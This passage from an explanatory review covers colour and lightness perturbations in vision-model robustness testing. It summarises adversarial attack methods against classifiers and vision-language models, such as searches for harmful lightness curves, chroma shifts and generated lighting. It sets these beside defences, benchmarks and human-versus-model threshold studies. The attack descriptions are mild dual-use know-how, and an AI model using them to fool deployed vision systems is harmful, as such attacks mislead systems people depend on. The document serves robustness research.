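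CIEDE2000 is also a questionable measure of colour difference in the areas where PerC's changes are hidden. Zhao and colleagues found the greatest improvement in smooth areas of saturated colour, but CIEDE2000 ranked last for saturated colours in the measurements by Basova and colleagues.

Other researchers soon varied the idea. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) used plain CIELAB distance, because CIEDE2000 takes a lot of computation to optimise. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* introduced a method that can minimise any of four measures, including CIEDE2000 and LPIPS. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022) confined its changes mainly to fine detail. This achieved part of the reduction in colour difference that a perceptual colour formula gives, even though the method doesn't minimise colour difference. Its C₂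 was 124 after 200 steps, compared with 91 for PerC-AL and 153 for C&W, both after 1,000 steps.

### Searching for a harmful lightness curve

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2022) changed only lightness in *ALA*. Their program converts an image to CIELAB, whose L* is the same as in CIELUV, and passes L* through a curve made of 64 straight segments, leaving a* and b* unchanged. It adjusts the slopes of the segments until the classifier fails.

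A curve that always rises keeps pixels in the same order from dark to light, as an ordinary tone adjustment does. Such curves made ResNet50 misclassify 84 per cent of 3,000 ImageNet photographs. Letting the curve also fall, and starting the search from random slopes, raised this to 99 per cent but made the pictures look unnatural. Huang and colleagues then kept L* within the original image's range and penalised nearly flat segments, which merge different greys into one. The final version succeeded on 97.5 per cent of images with ResNet50 and on 96 to 99 per cent with three other classifiers.

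These figures show that a harmful curve usually exists, but not how much lightness change the classifiers tolerate. ALA only keeps L* within the image's own range, so in a photograph with both black and white, a pixel can in principle move anywhere on the scale. A falling curve can also make a shadow lighter than the surface around it, which uniform darkening would not do.

The researchers also tried to reproduce the attack with real lamps. They photographed 50 objects, computed an adversarial version of each picture using a simpler curve, arranged the lighting to resemble it and took a second photograph. The classifier mislabelled 80 per cent of the objects in the second photographs. They do not report how often arbitrarily rearranging the lamps would have had the same effect, so it is unclear how much the search contributed.

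Further training on 6,000 images from the attack, together with ordinary photographs, raised ResNet50's accuracy on lightness-corrupted ImageNet-C images from 58.9 to 62.0 per cent. The baseline was the model before any further training, so some of the gain could come from the extra training itself rather than the attack images.

### Moving colour without lightness

*Adversarial Image Generation by Spatial Transformation in Perceptual Colorspaces* (Aydin and Temizel, 2023) describes an attack that moves the colour of each pixel a short distance across the picture but leaves every L* value in place. The attack exploits the fact that people see fine detail mainly through differences in lightness, which is also why JPEG files often store colour at a lower resolution.

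It used the same kind of test as PerC, with 1,000 photographs, Inception v3 and a specific wrong label required for each photograph. The table shows success rates, first with unrestricted shifts and then with shifts of less than one pixel in each direction. The last column shows the LPIPS distortion (lower is better) for unrestricted shifts at a higher confidence setting.

| Channels moved | Free shifts | Less than one pixel | LPIPS |
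|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green and blue | 100% | 99.8% | 0.327 |
| a* and b* of CIELAB | 95.7% | 89.2% | 0.022 |
| Cb and Cr of YCbCr | 95.0% | 86.1% | 0.019 |

Moving only colour lowers the attack's success rate by a few percentage points and reduces distortion by more than 90%. YCbCr, the encoding that JPEG uses, does about as well as CIELAB, although each of its channels is just a weighted sum of code values. The benefit here evidently came from separating colour from lightness, and uniform steps added little. The two researchers had already tried the idea in YUV, a similar encoding, in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021).

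### Searching over light sources

Later work has moved from colour values to lighting, and from classifiers to vision-language models. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, describe the light on a picture as the sum of several soft spots. Each has a centre (x_i, y_i), an intensity I_i and a radius r_i, so the light at a point z is

F(z) = Σ I_i exp(−‖z − (x_i, y_i)‖² / (2 r_i²))

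A generative model called IC-Light redraws the photograph under this lighting. The program tries many arrangements of light sources, then repeatedly generates new ones closer to the most harmful. It penalises large LPIPS distances from the original and light sources that crowd together. The search targeted versions of CLIP, which matches images with text, but the researchers report that the resulting pictures also significantly reduced the performance of models that answer in sentences, including LLaVA-1.6 and BLIP-2.

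The lighting is more realistic than what a single curve for the whole image produces, since one side of a face can darken while the other brightens. The tester has less control, however, because the intensities are settings for a generative model, not luminances, and redrawing a photograph can alter details as well as light. A tester could still measure the change in L* afterwards, but could not attribute an error to lightness alone.

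*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) studies spotlight attacks on robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. Its defence, ChromaGuard, widely varies the value, saturation, contrast and sharpness of training images but never their hue, so that the robot can still tell objects apart by colour. On a task that depended on colour, a small model trained this way succeeded in 88.8 per cent of attempts under attack. Success was 60 per cent when training left value as well as hue unchanged, and lower still, at 45 per cent, when value and saturation varied over narrower ranges. Without a spotlight, none of these versions picked up an object of the wrong colour.

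### Vision foundation models under common edits

Fixed tests give much milder results. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six versions of CLIP and DINO v2, general-purpose models that turn an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs use for tasks such as classification. For brightness, they followed Hendrycks and Dietterich and added 0.1 to 0.5 to the HSV value. For contrast, they multiplied each deviation from the mean by a factor of 0.3 to 0.7. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five evenly spaced levels, for two classifiers, one built on the CLIP model that gave the highest accuracy and the other on the DINO v2 model that did. Food101 is a collection of food photographs.

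| Alteration | CLIP, ImageNet | DINO v2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINO v2, Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 86.6 | 92.0 | 94.1 |
| Brightness | 66.3 | 85.7 | 88.4 | 90.8 |
| Contrast | 67.3 | 86.4 | 90.9 | 91.8 |
| Glass blur | 59.0 | 82.9 | 82.9 | 87.3 |

Brightness changes lowered scores by 1 to 4 points on average over five levels. The loss could be much larger at the top level, which turns every grey from code 128 upwards white. In a system that estimates distances from a single photograph, brightness changes raised the error only from 0.35 to 0.36. The contrast result partly reflects the chosen range, because the factors in ImageNet-C go down to 0.05.

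The researchers also measured how far the embeddings moved, which requires no labels. Their measure, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of an image and all its altered versions. It is 0 if the alterations have no effect, and at most 1 because every embedding has a length of 1. Across the nine kinds of alteration, the average radius correlated with the average loss of accuracy at between 0.89 and 0.94. A tester without labelled images could therefore use the radius to estimate which alterations will reduce accuracy most.

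The larger DINO v2 model was more stable than the smaller one under every alteration, but larger CLIP models were generally less stable than smaller ones.

### Vision-language models under gamma and hue changes

*On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification* reports a gamma test in which models judged whether each of 1,796 photographs was likely to contain private information. The gamma settings were 0.1, 0.4, 0.67, 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 10. They form reciprocal pairs, so a program that uses 1/γ as the exponent produces nearly the same images in the opposite order. The extreme settings change images severely, as an exponent of 10 lowers a light grey of code 200 from an L* of 81 to about 7 and turns a mid-grey black.

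LLaVA, the larger of the two vision-language models in this part of the study, was the most robust to these changes. On unaltered images, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on private and on public images) was 73 per cent. Its robustness does not imply good judgment, because even before any alteration it called many public images private. It was right on 89 per cent of private images but only 57 per cent of public ones. Across all the perturbations in the study, most of its changed answers went from public to private.

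Phi-3.5-Vision also appeared robust, but it looked steadier than it was because the researchers counted unclear answers as "private". It gave no clear answer for 7 per cent of the unaltered images, and that share grew under gamma changes. A specialised classifier with about 24 million parameters scored 75 per cent on the unaltered images, slightly higher than LLaVA, which has 13 billion parameters, but it did worse than LLaVA on much darker images.

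*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested hue instead. It used 493 images with questions that do not depend on colour, and shifted the HSV hue by 90, 180 or 270 degrees in the whole image, in the object the question asks about, or in the largest region unrelated to the question. This gives nine altered versions of each image. A model scores a point only if it answers correctly for the original and all nine altered versions.

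| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV-0.5B | 38.7% |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 52.3% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.4% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 83.0% |

The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. Scores rise with size within the InternVL2.5 family, but Eagle-X5-34B, a larger model from another family, scored only 67.1 per cent. All of these models are old, so the table is weak evidence about current ones.

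The scores look low partly because a model earns a point only if it answers all ten versions of a question correctly. A model that was right 97 per cent of the time on each version, with independent errors, would score only 74 per cent. The score also mixes robustness with ability, because a model gets no point for a question it gets wrong on the original image. Dividing the score by the accuracy on the original images would separate the two.

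Rotating the hue in HSV also changes lightness. The orange pixel (200, 100, 50) has an L* of 53.6, which becomes 71.6, 58.7 and 46.4 after the three rotations. A 180-degree rotation changes pure yellow to pure blue and lowers L* from 97 to 32. A wrong answer on a recoloured image could therefore come from the new hue or the new lightness. Rotating the hue angle in CIELUV or Jzazbz at constant L* or Jz would remove most of this ambiguity, although many of the new colours would fall outside the RGB gamut and need a rule for handling them.

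Liang and colleagues also found that colour sometimes misleads models. Converting pictures to greyscale improved accuracy on questions about colour illusions and camouflaged objects. For most other tasks, the models used colour to some extent.

### Severities in different units

The next table shows what several of these settings do to the L* of a mid-grey, code 128, which starts at 53.6.

| Test | Setting | Change in L* |
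|---|---|---|
| ReColorAdv in CIELUV | At most 6 units of L* | −6 to +6 |
| ReColorAdv in RGB | At most 25 codes per channel | About −10 to +10 |
| Vision foundation models | 0.1 to 0.5 added to HSV value | +10 to +46 |
| Privacy classification | Gamma of 0.1 to 10 | −54 to +41 |
| ColorBench | Hue turned by 90° to 270° | 0 |

The tests in the table differ widely in how much they change a mid-grey. The mildest brightness level for the foundation models changes it by more than ReColorAdv could in CIELUV. The table does not put the tests on a common scale, because the same calculation for another grey or a strong colour would give different numbers.

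The tests differ too much to show that models have become far more robust since 2019, when a smaller change cut accuracy to 3 per cent. Laidlaw and Feizi searched for a harmful mapping for each image, while the foundation models were tested on the same five brightness changes for every image. The classifiers and photographs were also different. Measuring progress would require running both kinds of test on the same old and new models.

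A brightness shift given as a percentage can be as ambiguous as a bare "brightness 0.2". *Training-Time Optical Priors for Wireless Capsule Endoscopy Classification* (2026), a study of images from a swallowed camera, tests "brightness shifts of ±20%" in 8-bit RGB. A dark grey of code 60 gains 21 units of L* if the program adds 20 per cent of the full range, but only 5 if it multiplies the code by 1.2.

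Tests that change the lighting itself use other units. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a simulated test for robots, changes the colour and direction of the light, the strength of highlights, and whether objects cast shadows. *TacEva* (2025), which evaluates touch sensors that use a built-in camera, relates the loss of accuracy to measured light intensity. No formula converts either scale to L*, because the effect on each pixel depends on the scene and the camera. Testers can still compute the change in L* afterwards if they keep matching images from before and after the lighting change.

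The tests also use different scores: an attack's success rate, an average over five brightness levels, a robot's completed tasks, and a point for ten correct answers. A loss of 2 points in one test is therefore not comparable to a loss of 10 in another, even if both tests changed L* by the same amount.

A limited search of preprints found no robustness test that perturbs images in Jzazbz, and none that shifts L* by fixed steps. ALA comes closest to a fixed-step L* test, but it fits a different curve to each image and sets no limit in L* units. The search therefore found no figure for how large a change in L* a current vision model tolerates.

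## Whether equal steps for people are equal steps for a model

CIELUV and Jzazbz are scaled to human judgments, but robustness tests use them to measure models. For example, a tester might report that a classifier fails after a change of 20 units of L*. Whether it is reasonable to use a human scale here depends on what the tester concludes from the number.

The visibility claim is that a change of 20 units looks about equally large to people wherever it occurs. The response claim is that the same change also shifts the model's features about as far on a dark red car as on a light grey one. Features are the numbers a network computes from an image on the way to its answer.

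Setting a tolerance requires only the visibility claim. The requirement "The answer must not change under any darkening of up to 20 units" limits the change to the image, regardless of how the model processes it. Comparing sensitivity across colours also requires the response claim. If a classifier tolerates 20 units on blue cars and 30 on grey ones, it fails after a smaller perceived change on blue cars. This does not show that its features react more strongly to blue, because 20 units on blue may be a larger step for the classifier than 20 units on grey.

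For greys, steps that look equal to people should be roughly equal for a model, because models receive code values, and the code values of greys rise almost linearly with L*. Equal steps in L* are therefore nearly equal steps in the input. This reasoning does not apply to strong colours, because L* gives a change in green far more weight than the same change in blue. A network's first layer does not have to weight the channels that way, although training might lead it to.

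### Pixel distances and what people notice

The usual alternative to a perceptual unit is a pixel norm, which combines the changes in all channel values into one distance:

‖x − x₀‖ₚ = (Σ |xᵢ − x₀,ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the pixel p-norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes. With p = 2, it is the straight-line distance, and as p grows, it approaches the size of the largest single change. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) found pixel norms in 27 of the 32 attack papers they surveyed. They then tested whether any value of p fits human perception.

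Participants started from a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation until they could just notice it. Each photograph had ten perturbations, including two adversarial patterns computed against the classifier Inception v3. Of 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks. If a norm described visibility, all the just-noticeable versions of a photograph would be the same distance from the original.

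With p = 1, the median distance for the panda differed by a factor of 120 between perturbations, from about 8,900 for scattered dots to 1,070,000 for one adversarial pattern. Two perturbations of the cat each changed 288 red values by the same number of codes, so they were equal in every norm. But people noticed the change at 37 codes when it was around the cat's eyes, and only at 62 when it was scattered over the picture, so no choice of p can account for the difference.

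Three other measures also failed: structural similarity (SSIM), the earth mover's distance between the images' histograms, and the distance between Inception v3's features. The norm with p = 3 varied least across the just-noticeable images, but still varied a lot. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) describes a smaller experiment in which 20 people picked the five images most similar to an original. They largely agreed with one another, but their choices differed from the p = 1 norm's ranking.

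Sen and colleagues did not test L*, CIEDE2000 or Jzazbz, so their result is evidence against pixel norms but does not show that perceptual spaces do better. The cat's eyes are a problem for perceptual spaces too, because an average colour difference over the image ignores where the change is. The experiment also gives a rough threshold for whole photographs, since the median participant noticed a perturbation that lightened every dark value of the panda and darkened every light one at 9.5 codes. For greys, that is about 3 to 5 units of L*, several times the threshold for uniform patches.

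Two equally visible changes to the macaw image had very different effects on Inception v3. At the point where people just noticed them, 288 scattered red dots moved the network's features by a median of 1.8, while an adversarial pattern moved them by 13.6, more than seven times as far. An adversarial pattern is an extreme case, but it shows that no measure of visibility alone can predict a network's response to every kind of change.

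### Colour thresholds in 50 encoders

For ordinary colour changes, the most direct study is *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026). It tested about 50 vision encoders, the networks that turn an image into features. Most were trained on labelled photographs, and the others on unlabelled images or images with text.

The researchers chose 18 reference colours and four levels of chroma (5, 20, 60 and 80). Around each reference they used CIEDE2000 to draw an ellipse containing the colours that people should be unable to tell from it. They then sampled 500 colours from a circle whose radius was twice the ellipse's longer radius, 250 inside the ellipse and 250 outside. The encoder turned a uniform patch of each colour into features. The 250 colours whose features were closest to those of the reference, by cosine distance (a measure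 of the angle between two lists of numbers), formed the model's region.

The score is the overlap between the human set G and the model's set P, called intersection over union:

IoU = |G ∩ P| / |G ∪ P|

A score of 1 means the sets are identical, and a score of 0 means they share no colours. The best encoder, AIM-v2, averaged about 0.22. Encoders trained on unlabelled images generally did best, while those trained with text were at both the top and the bottom of the ranking. VGG16, an old and simple network, scored about as well as much larger recent ones. Scores were lowest for blues. Ehab and colleagues concluded that the encoders match human thresholds only weakly, and that human-like colour sensitivity does not arise naturally from current training.

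Even the best encoder, which scored 0.22, did clearly worse than chance. An encoder that picked 250 of the 500 colours at random would on average pick 125 from inside the ellipse. The union would then contain 250 + 250 − 125 = 375 colours, giving a score of 125/375, or one third. A score of 0.22 corresponds to only about 90 correct picks, and random picks for a single reference would rarely differ from 125 by more than about 11.

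That is hard to believe, because it would mean that encoders systematically place colours outside the ellipse closer to the reference than colours inside it. An encoder that ranked colours only by their CIELAB distance from the reference would score about 0.8, even on an ellipse four times as long as it is wide. The paper's maps also show the features of several encoders varying along roughly the same axes as the human ellipses.

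More likely, the calculation differed from the description. If the 500 samples covered the circle evenly, for instance, the ellipse would contain at most a quarter of them. Chance would then be at most 0.14, and 0.22 would be a weak but real match. If the program picked the most distant colours by mistake, the most human-like encoders would have the lowest scores. Ehab and colleagues also suggest that high scores are easier to get at low chroma because the ellipses are smaller. Under the scoring they describe, the size of the ellipse should not matter, because the circle shrinks with it and chance stays at one third.

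Many colours with a chroma of 60 or 80 lie outside sRGB, which raises a further doubt about the stimuli. A cyan with an L* of 50, a chroma of 60 and a hue angle of 200 degrees, for example, would need a linear red value of −0.16. The paper does not explain how such colours were handled, and clipping them would change the distances between them. The human ellipses are also least certain for vivid colours, because CIEDE2000 did badly on them in the measurements by Basova and colleagues.

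Encoders may indeed lack human-like thresholds, but an overlap of 0.22 does not establish that. The ranking of encoders also cannot be relied on until someone recomputes the scores alongside a random baseline.

Even a perfect score would not establish that equal steps for people are equal steps for a model. The model's region always contains 250 colours, so the score depends only on the order of colours by distance from one reference. It therefore cannot be used to compare responses across colours, such as whether a just-noticeable step moves the features further at blue than at grey. The study also held luminance constant, so it does not test lightness.

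### Responses to lightness and contrast

Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, of human vision, ran nine tests on the encoders of 45 models. In most of them, they gave the encoder a plain grey field and the same field with a faint striped pattern, and computed the angle between the two sets of features, F₁ and F₂:

S = (1/π) arccos(F₁ · F₂ / (‖F₁‖ ‖F₂‖))

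S is 0 if the pattern has no effect on the features, and larger values mean a larger response. The researchers gave the encoders decimal values instead of whole-number codes so that rounding would not erase the faintest patterns.

One test varied the luminance of the field from 0.1 to 200 cd/m². In dim light, people need more contrast to see a pattern, and every model tested also responded less. The models' sensitivity fell faster than people's, especially in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. A pattern that is equally visible to people on a dark wall and a light one would therefore change these models' features less on the dark wall.

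This is evidence against the response claim near black, although the image format partly causes the weak response. On the assumed display, with a white of 400 cd/m², a luminance of 0.1 cd/m² corresponds to less than one code value. Cai and colleagues also suggest that the training photographs were mostly well exposed and had little information in their dark areas. To a tester, a model may look tolerant of changes in shadows because its features hardly react to them, but it may also miss a pedestrian standing there.

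The models resembled people more closely when the patterns were well above the threshold of visibility. A strong background pattern hides a faint one from people, and it weakened the responses of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP to a similar degree. These two models also came close to contrast constancy, the human tendency to see clearly visible stripes of equal contrast as equally strong whether they are fine or coarse. This is encouraging because most perturbations in robustness tests are well above threshold. But the agreement may somewhat overstate the similarity, because Cai and colleagues chose the angle from several distance measures because its results best matched human data. The tests also used patterns, which differ from a uniform shift in L*.

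There is little direct evidence on whether models respond evenly to equal steps in L*. According to *MindSet* (2024), a set of psychological experiments adapted for neural networks, earlier researchers tested VGG-16 for Weber's law, under which the smallest distinguishable change is a constant fraction of the starting level. They found a similar effect for line length but no reliable one for image intensity. This result is not evidence against an even response to L*, because sRGB encoding has already compressed the light intensities before the network receives them.

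*Image Statistics Predict the Sensitivity of Perceptual Quality Metrics* (2023) describes a test that could be adapted for this purpose. It raises the luminance of a patch on a black background from 2 to 80 cd/m² and measures the model's response at each level. The human response rises steeply at first and then levels off, but the responses of two of the models tested, 1F and 2F, were linear.

Models that answer in words allow another approach, which is to ask them. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, the researchers showed eight small open models patches of noise at 160 levels of contrast and asked whether a pattern was present. To the share of "yes" answers at contrast c they fitted the curve

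P(c) = 1 − exp(−(c/α)^β)

and took the contrast at which P reaches 50 per cent as the threshold. Sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold. Across coarse and fine patterns, the correlation between a model's sensitivity and that of people ranged from 0.31 to 0.86. The model with the best correlation, Qwen2.5VL-3B, had one of the largest errors in absolute sensitivity, so no model matched people in both respects.

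The thresholds also varied across the 25 wordings of the question. Instructions can shift a person's contrast threshold too, but here the wording was a major source of variation, particularly for the InternVL2.5 models. The fitted curve is always zero at zero contrast, so it doesn't account for a model that answers "yes" to a blank image. Some apparent differences in vision may therefore be differences in the models' bias towards answering "yes".

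### Recognition by people and networks

Other studies compare how well people and networks recognise the same altered images, without measuring internal responses. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested three networks and a few observers per experiment on twelve kinds of alteration. People and networks did about equally well on greyscale images and on images with altered colours. People did slightly better at low contrast and much better with noise or blur.

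Their most useful result for calibration is that a network trained on images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than guessing on images with uniform noise. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people. Shen and colleagues later found a milder mismatch. Four kinds of noise reduced human accuracy almost identically at a given level of visible damage, but at high levels most networks did better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise. Matching two perturbations by their effect on people therefore does not match their effect on a network.

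People are no longer clearly more accurate than models. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) created six artificial distortions unlikely to occur in training data and compared 58 vision models with 19 people in a laboratory. One distortion, the luminance checkerboard, divides the photograph into a grid and changes the luminance of alternate squares. On this distortion, the best model was far more accurate than the best person. A large vision transformer never trained on the distortion averaged 88 per cent accuracy over the five levels of distortion, compared with almost 100 per cent on unaltered images.

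Shen and colleagues had found a year earlier that no network matched average human accuracy over the full range of damage. The two results are not directly comparable, because the studies used different distortions and Shen and colleagues showed each image for 0.2 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds in the *LAION-C* experiment. But both studies found that models and people fail differently. Li and colleagues measured whether a model and a person made mistakes on the same images, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scores ranged from 0 to 0.4, and the more accurate models were not more human-like.

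### People as the standard

One reply to this evidence is that the model's response does not matter. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, argue that when a machine takes over a visual task from people, a change that does not affect a person's decision should not affect the machine's either. A driver recognises a car in dim light, so a driving system should too, even if dim light is a large change for the network.

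Hu and colleagues turned this into a requirement that a program can check. About 2,000 people judged whether photographs contained a car, before and after eight kinds of alteration. The researchers sorted the altered images by visible damage, Δv, and found the level at which human accuracy dropped significantly. For contrast changes to ImageNet photographs, that level was 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. The requirement is that, up to that level, a model must be at least as accurate on the altered images as on the originals.

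The requirement puts the burden of proof on the model. Under Gaussian noise, the accuracy of the classifier ResNet50 fell by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. The upper end of the 95 per cent range was

0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61 = 1.45

ResNet50 failed because this is above zero, although the data were also consistent with no drop. It might have passed with a larger sample.

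A tester can apply the same method to lightness by measuring human tolerance in units of L*. If people recognise a blue car until it is 35 units darker and the model fails at 20, the model would still fail first if the tester restated both limits in Jz or in code values. The perceptual space becomes important when the tester applies a limit measured on some images to others that people have not judged.

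Human tolerance is more useful as a minimum for models than as a target. On the luminance checkerboard, a model could match the best person and still be far behind the best models. Human tolerance is also not a useful standard for tasks where the model should find what people overlook.

### Reporting the model's response as well

The other reply is to keep the human unit and also measure how the model responds. From their curves of accuracy against visible damage, Shen and colleagues compute two scores that compare the model with people:

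human-relative score = 1 − (area by which people lead) / (area under the human curve)

superiority score = (area by which the model leads) / (area under the model's curve)

Suppose people are right 90 per cent of the time at every level, while the model is right 95 per cent of the time over the milder half of the range and 60 per cent over the harsher half. The human-relative score is 1 − 0.15/0.90 = 0.83, and the superiority score is 0.025/0.775 = 0.03. A single average would not show the model's small lead on mild changes.

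A tester can check whether equal steps of L* are equal for a model by computing the angle S between the model's features for the original and altered images at each step. Accuracy alone is not enough for this check. If S grows at the same rate for dark, light, grey and vividly coloured objects, the response claim holds well enough for that model and those images.

If it does not, the measurement helps to explain the failures. For the classifier that tolerates 20 units on blue cars and 30 on grey ones, an equal S at both points of failure means that the features change more per unit of L* on blue cars. If S is smaller for the blue cars, those images were probably closer to a change of label before the perturbation, and the colour unit is not the main cause.

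S cannot replace the human unit. It depends on which layer supplies the features and on how the tester measures distance, so an S of 0.1 in one model is not equivalent to 0.1 in another. It also does not measure whether a person would notice the change. Many commercial models do not expose their features, so the tester can only question them in words. The tester should then include unaltered images, to measure how often the model reports a change that is not there, and repeat the test with several wordings.
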